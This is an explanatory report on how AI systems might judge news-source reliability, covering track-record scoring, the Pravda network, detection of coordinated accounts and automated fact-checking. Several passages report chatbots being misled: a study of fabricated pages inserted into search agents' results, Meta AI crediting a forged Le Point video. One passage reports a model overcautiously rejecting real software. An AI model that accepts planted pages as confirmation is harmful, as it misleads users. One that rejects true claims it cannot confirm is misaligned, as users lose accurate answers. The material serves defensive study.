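For a new outlet, n is 0 and the formula returns the starting assumption. With a = b = 2 that is 0.50, the same score as an outlet that got 10 of 20 claims right, so a system should store the number of checks alongside the score. The starting score can also be exploited. If newcomers start at 0.50 and a propagandist's site has fallen to 0.20, its owner can get a higher score by registering a new domain. Starting everyone at 0.20 removes that incentive but gives honest newcomers a low score.

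A site's age is a poor substitute for a track record. The median age of the sites in CRED-1 is 14 years, and Loth and colleagues warn that a site's absence from their list does not show that it is reliable. Two groups have tried to predict ratings for unrated sites. *CrediBench* (2025) combines the links between sites, their text and changes over time, which raised accuracy in separating credible and non-credible sites from 56% to 85%. Its training data include phishing sites, which steal passwords and may be easier to spot than slanted news sites. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2026) describes a system that judges a site from its articles over time, with no prior knowledge of the site, much as a human fact-checker would.

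Local and non-English outlets may never acquire a track record. Africa has 34 fact-checking organisations for 1.37 billion people, and North America has about 7.3 times as many per person as Asia, according to *Justice in Misinformation Detection Systems* (2022). When a Western organisation does check a claim from elsewhere, it may lack the local context. Language models could fill part of the gap. *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs* (Mujahid, Azizov and colleagues, 2025) prompted models with professional fact-checkers' criteria to rate whole outlets, and analysed how the errors varied with an outlet's popularity and region. Those differences are important to test because a model's training data probably contains a great deal about Reuters and almost nothing about a provincial newspaper.

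### One outlet, several records

Lin and colleagues note that a single rating assumes an outlet's content is all of the same quality, which it rarely is. Weak sites often reprint Associated Press stories, so their records partly reflect another newsroom's work. The reliability of the state broadcaster in the dam example varies by subject. Suppose auditors check 100 of its claims and find that it got 89 of 90 right on trains, sport and weather, but only 4 of 10 right on the government's conduct. With a = b = 2, its overall score is 0.91, but it scores 0.97 on the routine subjects and 0.43 on the government.

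Scoring by subject is an established idea. Kucuk and colleagues describe DART, a truth-discovery method that gives each source a separate score for each field. Dividing a record this way leaves fewer claims per score, and the 0.43 is based on only ten. The outlet's overall record can be used to set a and b for a subject with few checks, but that would be a mistake for this broadcaster, because its record on weather is not evidence of its honesty about the inspectors. An ownership label is more useful here, since it shows which subjects to score separately.

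Separate scores still miss an outlet that slants the news without printing anything false. If the broadcaster never mentions the inspectors' warnings, its accuracy on the subject is perfect or undefined. Knowledge-Based Trust deliberately ignores omissions to avoid penalising sites that contain few facts. To measure omission, auditors have to start from events instead of articles. They could take 50 court judgments against officials, or 50 published inspection reports, and count how many the outlet covered. That share estimates the chance that the outlet reports a claim if it is true, which is the numerator of the likelihood ratio. A chatbot needs this figure to interpret the outlet's silence. Editors leave out most events for lack of space, so auditors would have to compare the outlet with others that serve the same audience.

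An outlet can also build a good record and then use it to spread falsehoods. Suppose 490 of its 500 checked claims were accurate, for a score of 0.98, and it then publishes ten falsehoods in the first week of a war. The score drops only to 0.96. Scoring by period reacts faster. If auditors count only the latest 40 claims, 30 of them accurate, the score is 0.73. But a shorter period means fewer claims and a noisier score, and any score drops only after someone has caught the first falsehood. Hwang and colleagues describe a similar weakness in their own system, which could go on trusting a reliable account after hackers had taken it over.

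Combining subject, period and ownership works better. If the auditors had kept a separate score for the war, starting from the ownership label's a = 4 and b = 16, the outlet would have begun the week at 0.20, regardless of its football results, and ended it at 0.13.

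## Network evidence: shared links, copied stories and amplifier accounts

Ownership labels can't identify operators who hide their ownership, and a site that opened last week has no track record. But outsiders can still compare the site's servers, the sources of its stories and the accounts that spread them with those of other sites. This network evidence can link an anonymous site to a known operator. It can also show how many separate observations a set of matching reports is based on.

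### Undeclared ties

The best-documented example is the Pravda network of pro-Russian sites, whose influence on chatbots' answers remains in dispute. VIGINUM (2024), the French state agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed it under the name Portal Kombat. The sites it examined had the same IP address (the number that identifies a machine on the internet) on a server in Russia, the same page code, the same design and sections, and the same external links. Each match could be innocent on its own, since unrelated sites often share a server through the same hosting company and many small publishers buy the same page template. Unrelated sites are much less likely to match on all of these and also carry the same stories. VIGINUM traced the network to TigerWeb, an IT company in occupied Crimea, and the European Union imposed sanctions on the company and its founder in July 2025.

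The same evidence also identifies known outlets that move to new domains. Several European internet providers block the main site of the Russian state broadcaster RT, but RT registered another domain within days of the invasion of Ukraine. DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) describes such mirror sites, which share IP addresses with the original. Comparing IP addresses would therefore find mirrors that a list of outlet names would miss.

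Researchers count the Pravda sites differently. CheckFirst's *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (2026) has the latest count, 88 websites in 47 languages as of 28 October 2026. DFRLab reported more than 150 websites and more than 80 languages in April 2026, and The Insider reported that VIGINUM originally found at least 193 sites. Part of the gap is probably due to what each group treats as a site, because the operators moved many separate domains under a single domain. DFRLab's *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025) counted 140 subdomains, aimed at more than 83 countries and regions.

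CheckFirst has collected 15,046,455 articles that the network has published since June 2023 and says that none of the content is original. The sites mostly republish Telegram channels, official websites and state media such as the news agencies TASS and RIA Novosti. Neither exposure nor sanctions stopped them. Within weeks of VIGINUM's report, EDMO (2024), a European observatory of disinformation, found that the network had expanded in the EU. The sites published 6.8 million articles in 2025 and 5.2 million in the first ten months of 2026, only about 7% fewer per day.

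In February 2026, twenty Pravda sites and nine Telegram channels reported that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had told Belgium's prime minister by phone that the situation at the front was "catastrophic". The posts were in eleven languages, but all came from one article by Radio Prima, a local Belgian station that mostly covers entertainment. No other Belgian or Ukrainian outlet reported the call, and DFRLab concluded that it probably never happened. Someone searching for confirmation in Greek and then in Polish would have found what looked like two separate reports. Software that looks for copied wording, like the software Waight and colleagues used on Chinese training data, would not have matched them, because a translation shares no phrases with its original. DFRLab could trace the story because the posts named the station.

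### What 150 copies are worth

Goldman's rule covers the extreme case, in which a copy made without any checking adds no evidence. Real outlets often fall between copying and independence. Survey statisticians have a formula for such cases, because people in the same household or village also tend to give similar answers. If n sources report something and the correlation between any two of them is ρ (rho), then

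effective number of independent reports = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The variance of an average measures how far it tends to stray from the truth. If n sources make independent errors with variance σ², their average has variance σ²/n. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance rises to σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. Their average is then as precise as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent sources.

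| Correlation between sources | 2 sources | 10 sources | 150 sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 10.00 | 150.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.82 | 5.26 | 9.43 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 1.99 |
| 0.95 | 1.03 | 1.05 | 1.05 |

For 150 sites with a correlation of 0.95, the calculation is 150 / (1 + 149 × 0.95), or about 1.05 independent reports. CheckFirst's figure of 88 sites also gives 1.05, so the disagreement over the network's size makes no difference here. However many sites an operator adds, the total never exceeds 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation. The 0.95 is an assumption, but any correlation close to 1 gives about one independent report.

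The effective number of reports can be used in Bayes' theorem, at least roughly, by raising the likelihood ratio of one report to that power. In the flooded railway example, one report with a ratio of 3 raised belief from 0.30 to 0.56. The 150 correlated copies have a combined ratio of about 3.2, which gives a belief of 0.58. A system that treated the copies as independent would raise 3 to the power of 150 and become almost certain.

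The correlation ρ must be between the sources' errors, not just between their reports. Two careful newspapers agree on most things because both are right, and a system that treated their agreement as copying would penalise them for accuracy. Developers therefore have to estimate ρ from shared mistakes or from direct signs of copying, such as a credit to the same original article.

AI systems also have to apply the formula to each group of related sources separately. Suppose a Belgian newspaper with its own reporter had confirmed the phone call. The network's 1.05 reports plus the newspaper's one would make 2.05. If a system instead pooled all 151 sources and used their average correlation of about 0.94, it would get 1.07, and the newspaper's confirmation would add almost nothing. The accuracy of the discount therefore depends on how well the system knows which sources are related.

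### Finding accounts that act together

Outsiders can inspect a website's address and page code, but they can't see who is logged in to a social media account, so researchers look for accounts that behave too much alike. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) describes a general method based on the assumption that people acting independently rarely make the same unusual choices.

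The researcher lists the links, images, hashtags or other people's posts that each account shared, and drops accounts that shared too little to compare. Each list becomes a row of numbers, with one entry for every item that any account shared. The similarity of two accounts is the cosine of the angle between their rows, which runs from 0 if they shared none of the same items to 1 if they shared the same items in the same proportions. If two accounts each shared ten links once, with eight in common, and every link counts equally, the cosine is 8 / (√10 × √10), or 0.8.

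However, links should not all count equally, because many unconnected accounts may share the same football result. The usual remedy is to multiply each entry by a weight that is larger for rarer items. Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, use ln(1 + N/m), where N is the number of accounts and m is the number that shared the item. With 10,000 accounts, a link shared by 5,000 of them has a weight of 1.1, and a link shared by five has a weight of 7.6. If the eight links the pair has in common were each shared by 5,000 accounts and their other links by five, the cosine falls from 0.8 to 0.08. In the reverse case, it rises to 0.99.

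Next, the researcher keeps only the strongest ties and looks for the groups of accounts they connect. Pacheco and colleagues did this with 11,669 accounts that had posted about the White Helmets, a volunteer organisation that disinformation campaigns targeted during Syria's civil war. They kept the top 0.5% of ties between accounts that had retweeted the same posts. One of the resulting groups spread messages supporting the White Helmets and another spread messages against them. Pacheco and colleagues recommend that a person then read each group's posts, because the calculation finds similar behaviour but not the reason for it.

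The weak point is the similarity cut-off, because busy accounts overlap by chance. To measure how much, Silva and colleagues randomly reassigned items to accounts while keeping each account about as active and each item about as popular as before. In randomized hashtag data from a Cuban influence operation, two accounts with ten hashtag uses each typically had a similarity of about 0.2, while two with 500 each typically scored above 0.9. If links behave similarly, a similarity of 0.8 is suspicious for two accounts that shared ten links each but unremarkable for two that shared 500 each. In the study, two real pairs both scored about 0.74, but fewer than 1% of the random versions matched that score for the quieter pair, compared with more than 90% for the busier pair.

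They then combined the evidence from retweets, hashtags and links and ranked accounts in nine operations that platforms had already identified. On average, the best version ranked a random account from the operation above a random ordinary account about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The result was almost perfect for a Venezuelan operation but only 34% for one of the Iranian ones. The method could score only fairly active accounts, which made up 124 of the 699 accounts in one Chinese operation.

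Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, measured how quickly pairs of accounts acted on the same item, across 26 known operations and seven kinds of action. Their method matched the known operations better than 20 earlier methods did. But it found an unusually dense cluster almost everywhere, including where the cluster was not the operation. When they pooled all seven kinds of action, typically only 4% to 22% of the accounts it picked out belonged to the operation, depending on how they defined chance. A dense cluster is therefore a reason to investigate, not in itself evidence of coordination.

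The mathematics also shows that some groups are undetectable by any method, because they are too small or too loosely synchronised for the size of the crowd around them. In theory, combining M equally informative kinds of evidence reduces the signal needed from each by a factor of √M, so four kinds would halve it. The gain was smaller in the real data because the average pair of accounts overlapped in only 1.34 of the seven kinds of action.

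### What amplifier accounts do

Amplifier accounts mainly spread other people's posts, and the simplest measure of their effect is the share of a source's engagement that comes from them. Schliebs, Bailey and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute, in *China's Inauthentic UK Twitter Diplomacy* (2021), collected every reaction to tweets by China's ambassador in London and his embassy between June 2020 and January 2021. They identified 62 coordinated accounts, about 1% of those that amplified the ambassador or the embassy. These accounts produced 44% of the ambassador's retweets and 20% of the replies he received. In some weeks they produced about three-quarters of his retweets.

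Several kinds of evidence suggested that the accounts were coordinated, and together they are far stronger than a single similarity score. The operators had created 18 of the accounts in five batches, many within minutes of one another. Sixteen accounts that had been silent since the start of the study began amplifying the diplomats on 12 and 13 August. On average, the accounts' replies contained 49 phrases that the ambassador or embassy had also used, compared with 0.5 for other users. More than half of the accounts posted replies that matched another account's word for word, which none of the more than 6,000 users in the comparison group did. However, Schliebs and colleagues could not establish who ran the accounts or how many operators there were.

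Few real people seem to have noticed the accounts, which had hardly any genuine followers and whose replies drew little further reaction. But they raised retweet counts, which recommendation algorithms use and which an AI system might take as a sign of public support. The companion audit, *China's Public Diplomacy Operations* (2021), covered 189 Twitter accounts of Chinese diplomats and embassies worldwide. More than one in ten retweets of these accounts came from users whom Twitter later suspended, and nearly half came from the most active 1% of retweeters. Suspension is a rougher measure than the London analysis because Twitter suspends people for many reasons. The audit also found that Twitter had put a government label on only 14% of the diplomats' accounts.

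The more recent *Israel-Hamas War on X* (Elmas, Silva and colleagues, 2026) examined whether coordinated groups spread falsehoods, applying Pacheco's method to 4.5 million tweets from late 2023. The researchers compared accounts by links, hashtags, images, wording and the people they retweeted, and kept only the strongest 1 in 100,000 ties. This left 11 groups totalling 541 accounts. The largest group mainly amplified accounts associated with Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Accounts in another group had pasted the same appeal for restraint from a campaign by an American Quaker lobbying organisation.

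The researchers then examined the 191 posts that at least five accounts in a group had retweeted. They judged 12 misleading, all from three groups. In one group, all eight members had retweeted posts that passed off a video of a 2013 student protest in Egypt as proof that Al Jazeera had staged deaths in Gaza. Most of the other groups promoted political causes, religious solidarity or humanitarian appeals. The figure of 12 may be an undercount, because GPT-5.2 sorted the posts and a researcher checked only those it had flagged. It may also be an overcount, because six of the 12 concerned responsibility for the explosion at Gaza's Al-Ahli hospital, which investigators still dispute. Even allowing for errors in both directions, coordination was a poor guide to whether a post was false. The researchers also found that removing the accounts that spread the most misleading posts would greatly reduce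 the spread of such posts, while removing the busiest amplifiers overall would reduce it much less.

### Spreading reliability over links

Links between websites can supply a rough reliability score for outlets that nobody has rated. *Reliability Estimation of News Media Sources* (Burdisso, Sánchez-Cortés and colleagues, 2024) models a reader who follows links at random from one news site to another. The reader gains a point on reaching a site known to be reliable and loses a point on reaching one known to be unreliable. The paper compares several ways of turning this into a score. One raises a site's score when reliable sites link to it and lowers the score when the site links to unreliable ones.

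Suppose a reliable newspaper sends 20% of its links to an unrated site, and that site sends 60% of its own links to a known hoax site. The method uses a discount factor, here 0.5, to reduce the effect of more distant links. The unrated site gains 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 from the newspaper and loses 0.60 for its links to the hoax site, which gives it a score of −0.50. Any score of zero or below counts as unreliable. A blog that sends half its links to this site loses 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.15, even if it has never linked to the hoax site. The calculation repeats until the scores stop changing, so a few hundred ratings can spread to thousands of sites.

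The researchers used the English-language articles in a multilingual collection of 103 million news articles to map about 17,000 news sites and 909,000 connections. The estimated scores had a rank correlation of 0.80 with journalists' scores. This is near the top of the range that Lin and colleagues found between pairs of expert rating sets, although the outlets and measures differ. When the method only had to label sites as reliable or unreliable, it reached an F1 score of 81 out of 100, a measure that penalises both false alarms and misses. Links can therefore reproduce much of what professional raters would say, including any mistakes the raters share.

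Reliability scores based on links may partly reflect politics. *Detection and Discovery of Misinformation Sources using Attributed Webgraphs* (2024) cites studies in which news sites in the United States, Britain and central Europe clustered by political leaning. If the starting list of unreliable sites leans to one political side, careful outlets on that side will lose points because of the sites they are linked with.

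Links don't always express approval. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found links to the Pravda network on the sites of *The Washington Post*, George Mason University and NewsGuard, which has published reports criticising the network. A method that counts links but ignores the sentences around them would lower NewsGuard's score because it documented propaganda, and would slightly raise the score of the Pravda sites. A language model could use those sentences to tell whether a link cites a page as a source or warns readers about it, but it would have to process far more text.

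### When a tie should count against a source

Genuine supporters often coordinate their posts, which can make them hard to tell from fake accounts. In tweets from around the 2018 US midterm elections, the largest group that Pacheco and colleagues found on a single day was 404 accounts whose owners had presumably signed up for an app that posted calls for gun control whenever someone died from gun violence. Share buttons on news sites also produce identical messages, and most of the coordinated accounts in two of Pacheco's three tests looked more like people than bots. Schliebs and colleagues note that nationalist volunteers who defend China online leave traces much like those of a state operation. Even institutions with good access to data have disagreed about such cases. In 2020 the US State Department accused Beijing of using fake accounts to amplify its diplomats, and Twitter replied that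 the data it had received did not support the claim.

An outlet also doesn't choose who shares its work. Elmas and colleagues measured "coordination reliance", the proportion of an account's retweets that come from one coordinated group. Some accounts depended heavily on their group, while the American commentator Jackson Hinkle, whom several groups promoted, had a large following outside them. A sensible response is to subtract the group's shares from the measure of popularity and leave the reliability score unchanged. Otherwise anyone could lower a newspaper's reliability score by buying a few hundred accounts to praise it. The scoring rule in the worked example prevents similar abuse by ignoring links from unreliable sites to the outlet being scored. But a site's operators do choose to run a mirror, copy state media or link to hoaxes, so those ties can fairly count against the site.

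Most developers also can't get much of the evidence about accounts, whereas page code and copied text are open to everyone. Schliebs and colleagues analysed Twitter partly because it released more detail than Facebook did, but Twitter has since cut off much of that data. Elmas and colleagues worked with tweets from 2023. Silva and Iannucci each tested their methods on operations that had already been exposed, so the methods may work best on the kinds of operation that platforms already know how to catch. A search tool shows a chatbot the page but not the accounts that promoted it. Companies that run both a chatbot and a social network, as Meta does, could supply that information.

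Operators can also adapt to detection by varying their timing and wording, and Pacheco and colleagues predicted in 2020 that language models would make it easy to paraphrase a message. So far many have not needed to adapt, since the groups in Elmas's data still relied on plain retweeting and pasted text. Paraphrasing a report adds no evidence. A chatbot can check whether each new report names a witness, document or photograph that the earlier ones lacked, without knowing who runs the site. If forty sites in eleven languages report that the army emptied the valley before the dam collapsed, and every version leads back to the state broadcaster, their combined likelihood ratio is still 1.125, the same as the broadcaster's alone.

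## Checking the claim itself, and when to fall back on the source

Ownership labels, track records and network ties help an AI system estimate how reliable a report is likely to be, but they can't show whether it is true. Checking the report's claims tests that directly, and language models can now do much of this work without human help. However, they make many mistakes, and their evidence comes from other sources, so they still have to decide which sources to believe.

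### From an answer to a verdict

Early automated fact-checkers treated spotting claims, finding evidence and judging whether the claims were true as separate tasks, according to DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*. Researchers developed them using collections of claims such as FEVER (2018). A single language model can now do all three tasks. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) used one to check 7,583 AI Overviews, the summaries Google puts above its search results.

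Their system first split each Overview into short claims. Each claim had to state one fact and make sense on its own, so a claim about an Oscar winner had to name Ryan Coogler instead of calling him "he". Two people checked the results for 100 Overviews and found only 24 faulty claims among 1,379. But the system had missed 273 facts, about one in six, and it can't check facts it doesn't extract.

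The next step is to find evidence. Xu and colleagues used only the pages that Google had cited, because they were checking whether each Overview matched its sources. To check whether a claim is true, a system also has to search beyond those pages, preferably for pages that might contradict it.

A model then compares the claim with each page. Xu and colleagues' model chose among five labels: clear support, vaguer support, disagreement between the cited pages, contradiction, and no mention. One claim in an Overview was that the Artemis II mission orbited the Moon. According to a cited page, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit, so the model marked the claim as contradicted. Another claim was that the ticket seller AXS had tickets for the Coachella festival. The model marked it as not mentioned because no cited page named AXS. Human reviewers agreed with 98 of the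 100 labels they examined.

A model can also misquote a page. To guard against this, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, had models copy out the passage they relied on. Ordinary code then checked that the passage was on the page, and another model judged what the passage established. This stops invented quotations, but the model may still misinterpret a genuine passage.

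Neither of these systems traces a claim to its first publication, which matters when many pages carry the same story. A checker can follow each page's links and credits back to the earliest version, as DFRLab did with the doubtful phone call that twenty Pravda sites had taken from one Belgian radio station. This also shows whether the outlet everyone credits actually published the story.

The system can then give a verdict. Pavlíček and colleagues allowed four: supported, refuted, conflicting evidence and not enough information. The last lets a system abstain instead of guessing.

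### How often the checkers are wrong

DeVerna and colleagues gave 15 models from 2024 and early 2025 more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had checked. The models had to choose one of PolitiFact's six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", or say that they lacked information. Standard models without web access had F1 scores of about 0.1 to 0.3, where 1 is perfect. Extra reasoning barely helped, and web search helped only moderately, even though PolitiFact's articles were online.

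The researchers then supplied summaries of PolitiFact's articles, which raised scores by 233% on average and brought GPT-4o's to 0.90. But each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the researchers graded the models against those verdicts, so the models mainly had to find the right article and trust it. The test shows how useful a good fact-check is to a model, but it reveals much less about whether a model could have reached the same verdict from raw evidence.

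Pavlíček and colleagues tested that more directly. They took 300 real-world claims, mixed the evidence that annotators had collected for each one with passages about other claims, and asked small, openly available models for verdicts. The smallest model, with 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), was right on 186 claims, or 62%. A model from the same family with 27 billion parameters was right on 156. It declined to decide much more often and was no more accurate when it did decide. Taking the majority verdict from five runs of the smallest model raised its total to 196. Stronger commercial models would probably do better, and the sample deliberately included extra claims of the hardest kinds. Still, the best of these methods was wrong about a third of the time, even though it had been given the right evidence.

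Audits of finished products check whether the cited pages support the answer. Xu and colleagues checked 98,020 claims and found that 11.0% lacked this support. The pages contradicted the claim or one another in 4.1% of cases and didn't mention the claim in 7.0%. Part of the 11.0% is measurement error, because the researchers couldn't read social media pages and weather sites had often updated their figures by the time the researchers collected them. If the uncollected social media pages supported every doubtful claim in the AI Overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%.

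Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, estimated that cited pages supported only 56.7% of the statements that cited them in answers to health questions, compared with about 95% of the health claims in Xu and colleagues' study. The two studies used different checking software and very different questions. Agnoli and colleagues used long, realistic descriptions of medical problems, while Xu and colleagues used popular searches, which produced only 74 health Overviews. Agnoli and colleagues' classifier agreed with people on 81 of 100 statements and was usually too strict when it disagreed, although the 56.7% already allows for that. The rate of unsupported claims for one set of questions is therefore a poor guide to the rate for another.

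Support from a cited page also doesn't make an answer accurate. Agnoli and colleagues had a model grade the Overviews against criteria written by physicians. Overviews with well-supported statements scored no better than the others (correlation 0.01), and those without citations scored about the same as those with them. Google's model may have answered from its training data and attached pages afterwards, though the study could not test this.

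Of the accuracy points the Overviews lost, 89% were for missing content rather than false statements. Splitting an answer into claims can't reveal omissions, such as a missing warning. A checker needs a separate list of what a good answer should contain, much as auditors need a list of events to measure what a broadcaster leaves out.

Models also give verdicts when they should abstain. When Pavlíček and colleagues withheld the relevant evidence and left only passages about other claims, the models still gave verdicts in 7% to 14% of cases. Some of those verdicts may have been right, since a model can know a fact from training. Commercial chatbots now decline fewer questions about news, which lets them correct falsehoods but also repeat them. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that most chatbots declined many questions about news and politics in 2024 but answered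 all of NewsGuard's test questions a year later. Over the same year, the share of answers containing false information rose from 18% to 35%.

### Asking for the evidence again

Users can ask a chatbot to check its own answer. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, Bothell, told NPR that he asks for a "second whack" at the question, in which the chatbot looks at the evidence and sources and summarises them. He said the second response is usually better.

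Caulfield asks for evidence in neutral terms. Willison (2025), in *Is the LLM response wrong, or have you just failed to iterate*, describes him asking Google's AI Mode for the evidence for and against a photograph being a real picture of a woman named Shirley Slade. The reply began without taking a side and concluded that the photograph was fake. Caulfield doesn't recommend starting with this request. In *What does "Investigate the evidence" mean in the SIFT for AI proposal*, he gives an example in which he asked straight away for evidence about a bowling company and the sociologist Robert Putnam, who wrote about the decline of community life. Without an earlier answer for context, AI Mode treated the question more like one about whether to go bowling.

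Caulfield's advice seems to conflict with research that Pavlíček and colleagues cite, in which models that reviewed their own answers without outside help made correct answers wrong at least as often as they corrected wrong ones. The difference is probably that asking a chatbot to look at the sources can make it search the web again, whereas asking "are you sure?" gives it no new information. Caulfield's advice comes from long experience with these tools, not from a controlled test.

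### The Le Point video

On 10 April 2026, pro-Russian Telegram channels spread a video bearing the logo of the French magazine *Le Point*. It claimed that one in three Ukrainian soldiers sent to France for treatment in 2025 had refused to go home, and that more than 20,000 of them were in the country illegally. When NPR and NewsGuard asked Meta AI about the claim, it attributed the story to *Le Point*, though it noted further down that it had found no confirmation from either government.

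Meta AI would have gotten very different results from the signals in the earlier sections depending on whether it applied them to the magazine or to the channels that spread the video.

| Signal | For *Le Point* | For those who spread the video |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership label | None, since the magazine is private | Russian state for Sputnik Belarus, and unknown for anonymous channels |
| Track record | Good, as one expects of an established magazine | Poor or missing |
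| Network evidence | No suspicious ties | One video, repeated by pro-Russian channels and the Pravda network |
| Search of the magazine's own pages | No such video or article | Not applicable |

Suppose the claim has a 5% chance of being true before anyone reports it, and a *Le Point* investigation has a likelihood ratio of 20. A system that trusts the logo on the video raises the probability to 51%. If it instead treats the video as the work of anonymous channels that would post such a story whether or not it was true, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 5%. The whole increase comes from a logo that anyone can copy, and the magazine's good record makes the error larger.

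Gwara Media's *No, over 20,000 Ukrainian soldiers didn't desert after being sent to France* (2026) describes how fact-checkers at a newsroom in Kharkiv examined the video. They searched *Le Point*'s website and social media pages and found neither the video nor the investigation. The magazine's real videos have French captions, while this one had English captions. The video also attributed a warning about the soldiers to Nathalie Arthaud, spokesperson of a French far-left party, but the clip of her came from a 6 April video in which she criticised Donald Trump's Iran policy without mentioning Ukrainian soldiers. A picture of a hospital in the video came from Latvia.

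Finding nothing is stronger evidence that an article doesn't exist when the search is more thorough. If there is a 50% chance that *Le Point* published a story, and a search would find a real article 95% of the time, finding nothing lowers that chance to about 5%. If the magazine's site blocked the chatbot's search tool, so that the search would find only half of its articles, the chance would fall only to 33%. A chatbot should therefore distinguish finding nothing on a site from being unable to search it.

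Impersonation is common enough that AI systems should routinely check attributions. StopFake, a fact-checking site, found another video with *Le Point*'s logo, which claimed that 22,000 French mercenaries were in Ukraine. It also described fakes imitating *Le Figaro* and Reuters. Full Fact's *Ukrainian Embassy did not tell French farmers to stop protesting* examines a video that copied Euronews's style. The fact-checkers searched Euronews's website and social media channels and found no sign of it, and a Euronews spokesperson confirmed that the video was fake.

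Professional journalists sometimes make the same mistake as Meta AI. DFRLab's *How a forged France 24 report fueled a radioactive lie* (2025) describes how the Armenian outlet MediaMax repeated a false story about France and Armenia from CourrierFrance24.fr, a site it had confused with the French broadcaster France 24. A system that compares the site's web address with the broadcaster's real one would catch this before judging any source's reliability.

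### Checking one source against another

The main objection to verification is that it is circular. Every check of the *Le Point* video relied on another source, including the magazine's website and Ukraine's health ministry. A critic can argue that verification only moves the problem of trust to another source, and that a system that doesn't know whom to believe can't begin. DeVerna and colleagues' results partly support this objection, since models became good fact-checkers mainly when they were given PolitiFact's conclusions.

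The sources a checker falls back on often require much less trust than the original claim did. *Le Point*'s own website is the best authority on what *Le Point* has published, even for a reader who thinks the magazine is biased or careless. Primary documents such as court judgments, company accounts and railway timetables have a similar advantage. A reader can doubt whether a judgment was fair and still accept that the court issued it.

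Gwara Media also asked Ukraine's health ministry for figures. The ministry replied that France had treated 239 Ukrainian patients, military and civilian, over four years. The ministry had an interest in denying the story and would probably have done so even if it were true, so the denial alone is weak evidence. The count is stronger evidence. If 20,000 soldiers were one in three of those sent to France, France must have received about 60,000 in a single year, roughly 250 times the ministry's four-year total. Even if the ministry had undercounted by a factor of a hundred, the true total would be too low to support the story, so a checker only needs to trust that the count is roughly right.

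Physical and technical records also reduce the trust required, because other people can repeat the check. Anyone can compare the hospital picture with the Latvian original or look up the registration date of CourrierFrance24.fr. Gwara Media works in a country at war with Russia, which gives its staff a motive to discredit Russian claims, but its readers don't have to take its word for where the footage came from.

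Reports against a source's own interest also carry extra weight, like the state broadcaster's story about the ignored inspectors in the dam example. MediaMax's apology is another such report. News outlets seldom admit to serious errors they didn't make, so the apology is good evidence that the story had no basis in France 24's reporting. A checker still has to know the source's interests, some of which may be hidden, such as harming a rival within the same government.

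The strongest mathematical reply is that the likelihood ratios of independent reports multiply. Four such reports with a modest ratio of 3 each have a combined ratio of 81, which would raise belief that the railway flooded from 0.30 to 0.97. No single source has to be especially trustworthy, since four unconnected sources are unlikely to make the same mistake. But the reports must actually be independent, and language models are often bad at telling whether they are.

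Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, inserted fabricated pages into the search results of 13 models. They asked each model 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, with clean results and with six kinds of manipulated ones, and counted how often it recommended the product or service that the fabricated pages promoted. The rate ranged from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash, with an average of 13.4%. These figures assume that the manipulated pages have already reached the search results, so the rate in ordinary use should be lower.

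When the researchers showed Gemini 3 Flash more copies of the same page, the rate at which it was misled barely changed. When they added different pages that agreed, the rate rose from 39% with one page to 55% with two and 77% with three. The model took agreement between apparently different publishers as confirmation, although one attacker had written all the pages. Network evidence, such as shared servers or page code, may reveal the common author. Models also judged their own misled answers poorly. On questions about consumer technology, they gave these answers an average credibility score of 0.61 out of 1, while an outside model gave them 0.30.

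Telling models to scrutinise and compare sources reduced the rate in all three models that Chen and colleagues tested this way, but not to zero. Models can also be too cautious. In a small test with no manipulated pages, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected a real piece of software, or the add-ons for it, in eight of ten cases. A checker that rejects whatever it can't confirm will also reject many true claims about new things.

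The critic is therefore right that verification can't fully replace trust in sources. But it can replace one large judgement, such as whether to believe a magazine's supposed exposé, with several smaller ones the system has better grounds for making.

### When there is little to check against

Verification works worst in data voids, where little reliable information is available, and a newly invented event starts out in one. *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation* reports a test of four leading models on 63 fabrications from eight known influence operations. Across 2,268 responses, the models rejected the fabrications 81% of the time and repeated them 3% of the time. The remaining 16% left the user unable to tell whether the claim was true.

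The models rejected 93% of fabrications that a certified fact-checking organisation had debunked, compared with 76% of those that nobody had debunked. Some of this gap may arise because fact-checkers tend to choose prominent falsehoods, which other outlets are also more likely to have covered. But the models also echoed the vocabulary of published corrections that had appeared in time for training, which is evidence that the fact-checks themselves contributed. This fits what Morgan Wack, the Zurich researcher, told NPR about his own work on fact-checks in training data.

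Fact-checkers can't cover every claim. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) estimates that the world's more than 400 fact-checking organisations produce about 110,000 checks a year, a tiny fraction of the number of articles that the Pravda network alone publishes. The same study found that language models were especially weak at checking factual statements and at checking claims in under-represented languages, where users are also less likely to find a human fact-check.

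Chatbots are more likely to fail on new, fast-spreading falsehoods, but they eventually come across the fact-checks, according to Germany's international broadcaster DW. Even then, they don't always use them. Full Fact asked several chatbots the same questions before and after it published its corrections. When asked about some AI-generated images of Earth, Grok and one Gemini model used the fact-checks to give the right answer, while two other Gemini models kept giving incorrect information.

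### When a check is worth its cost

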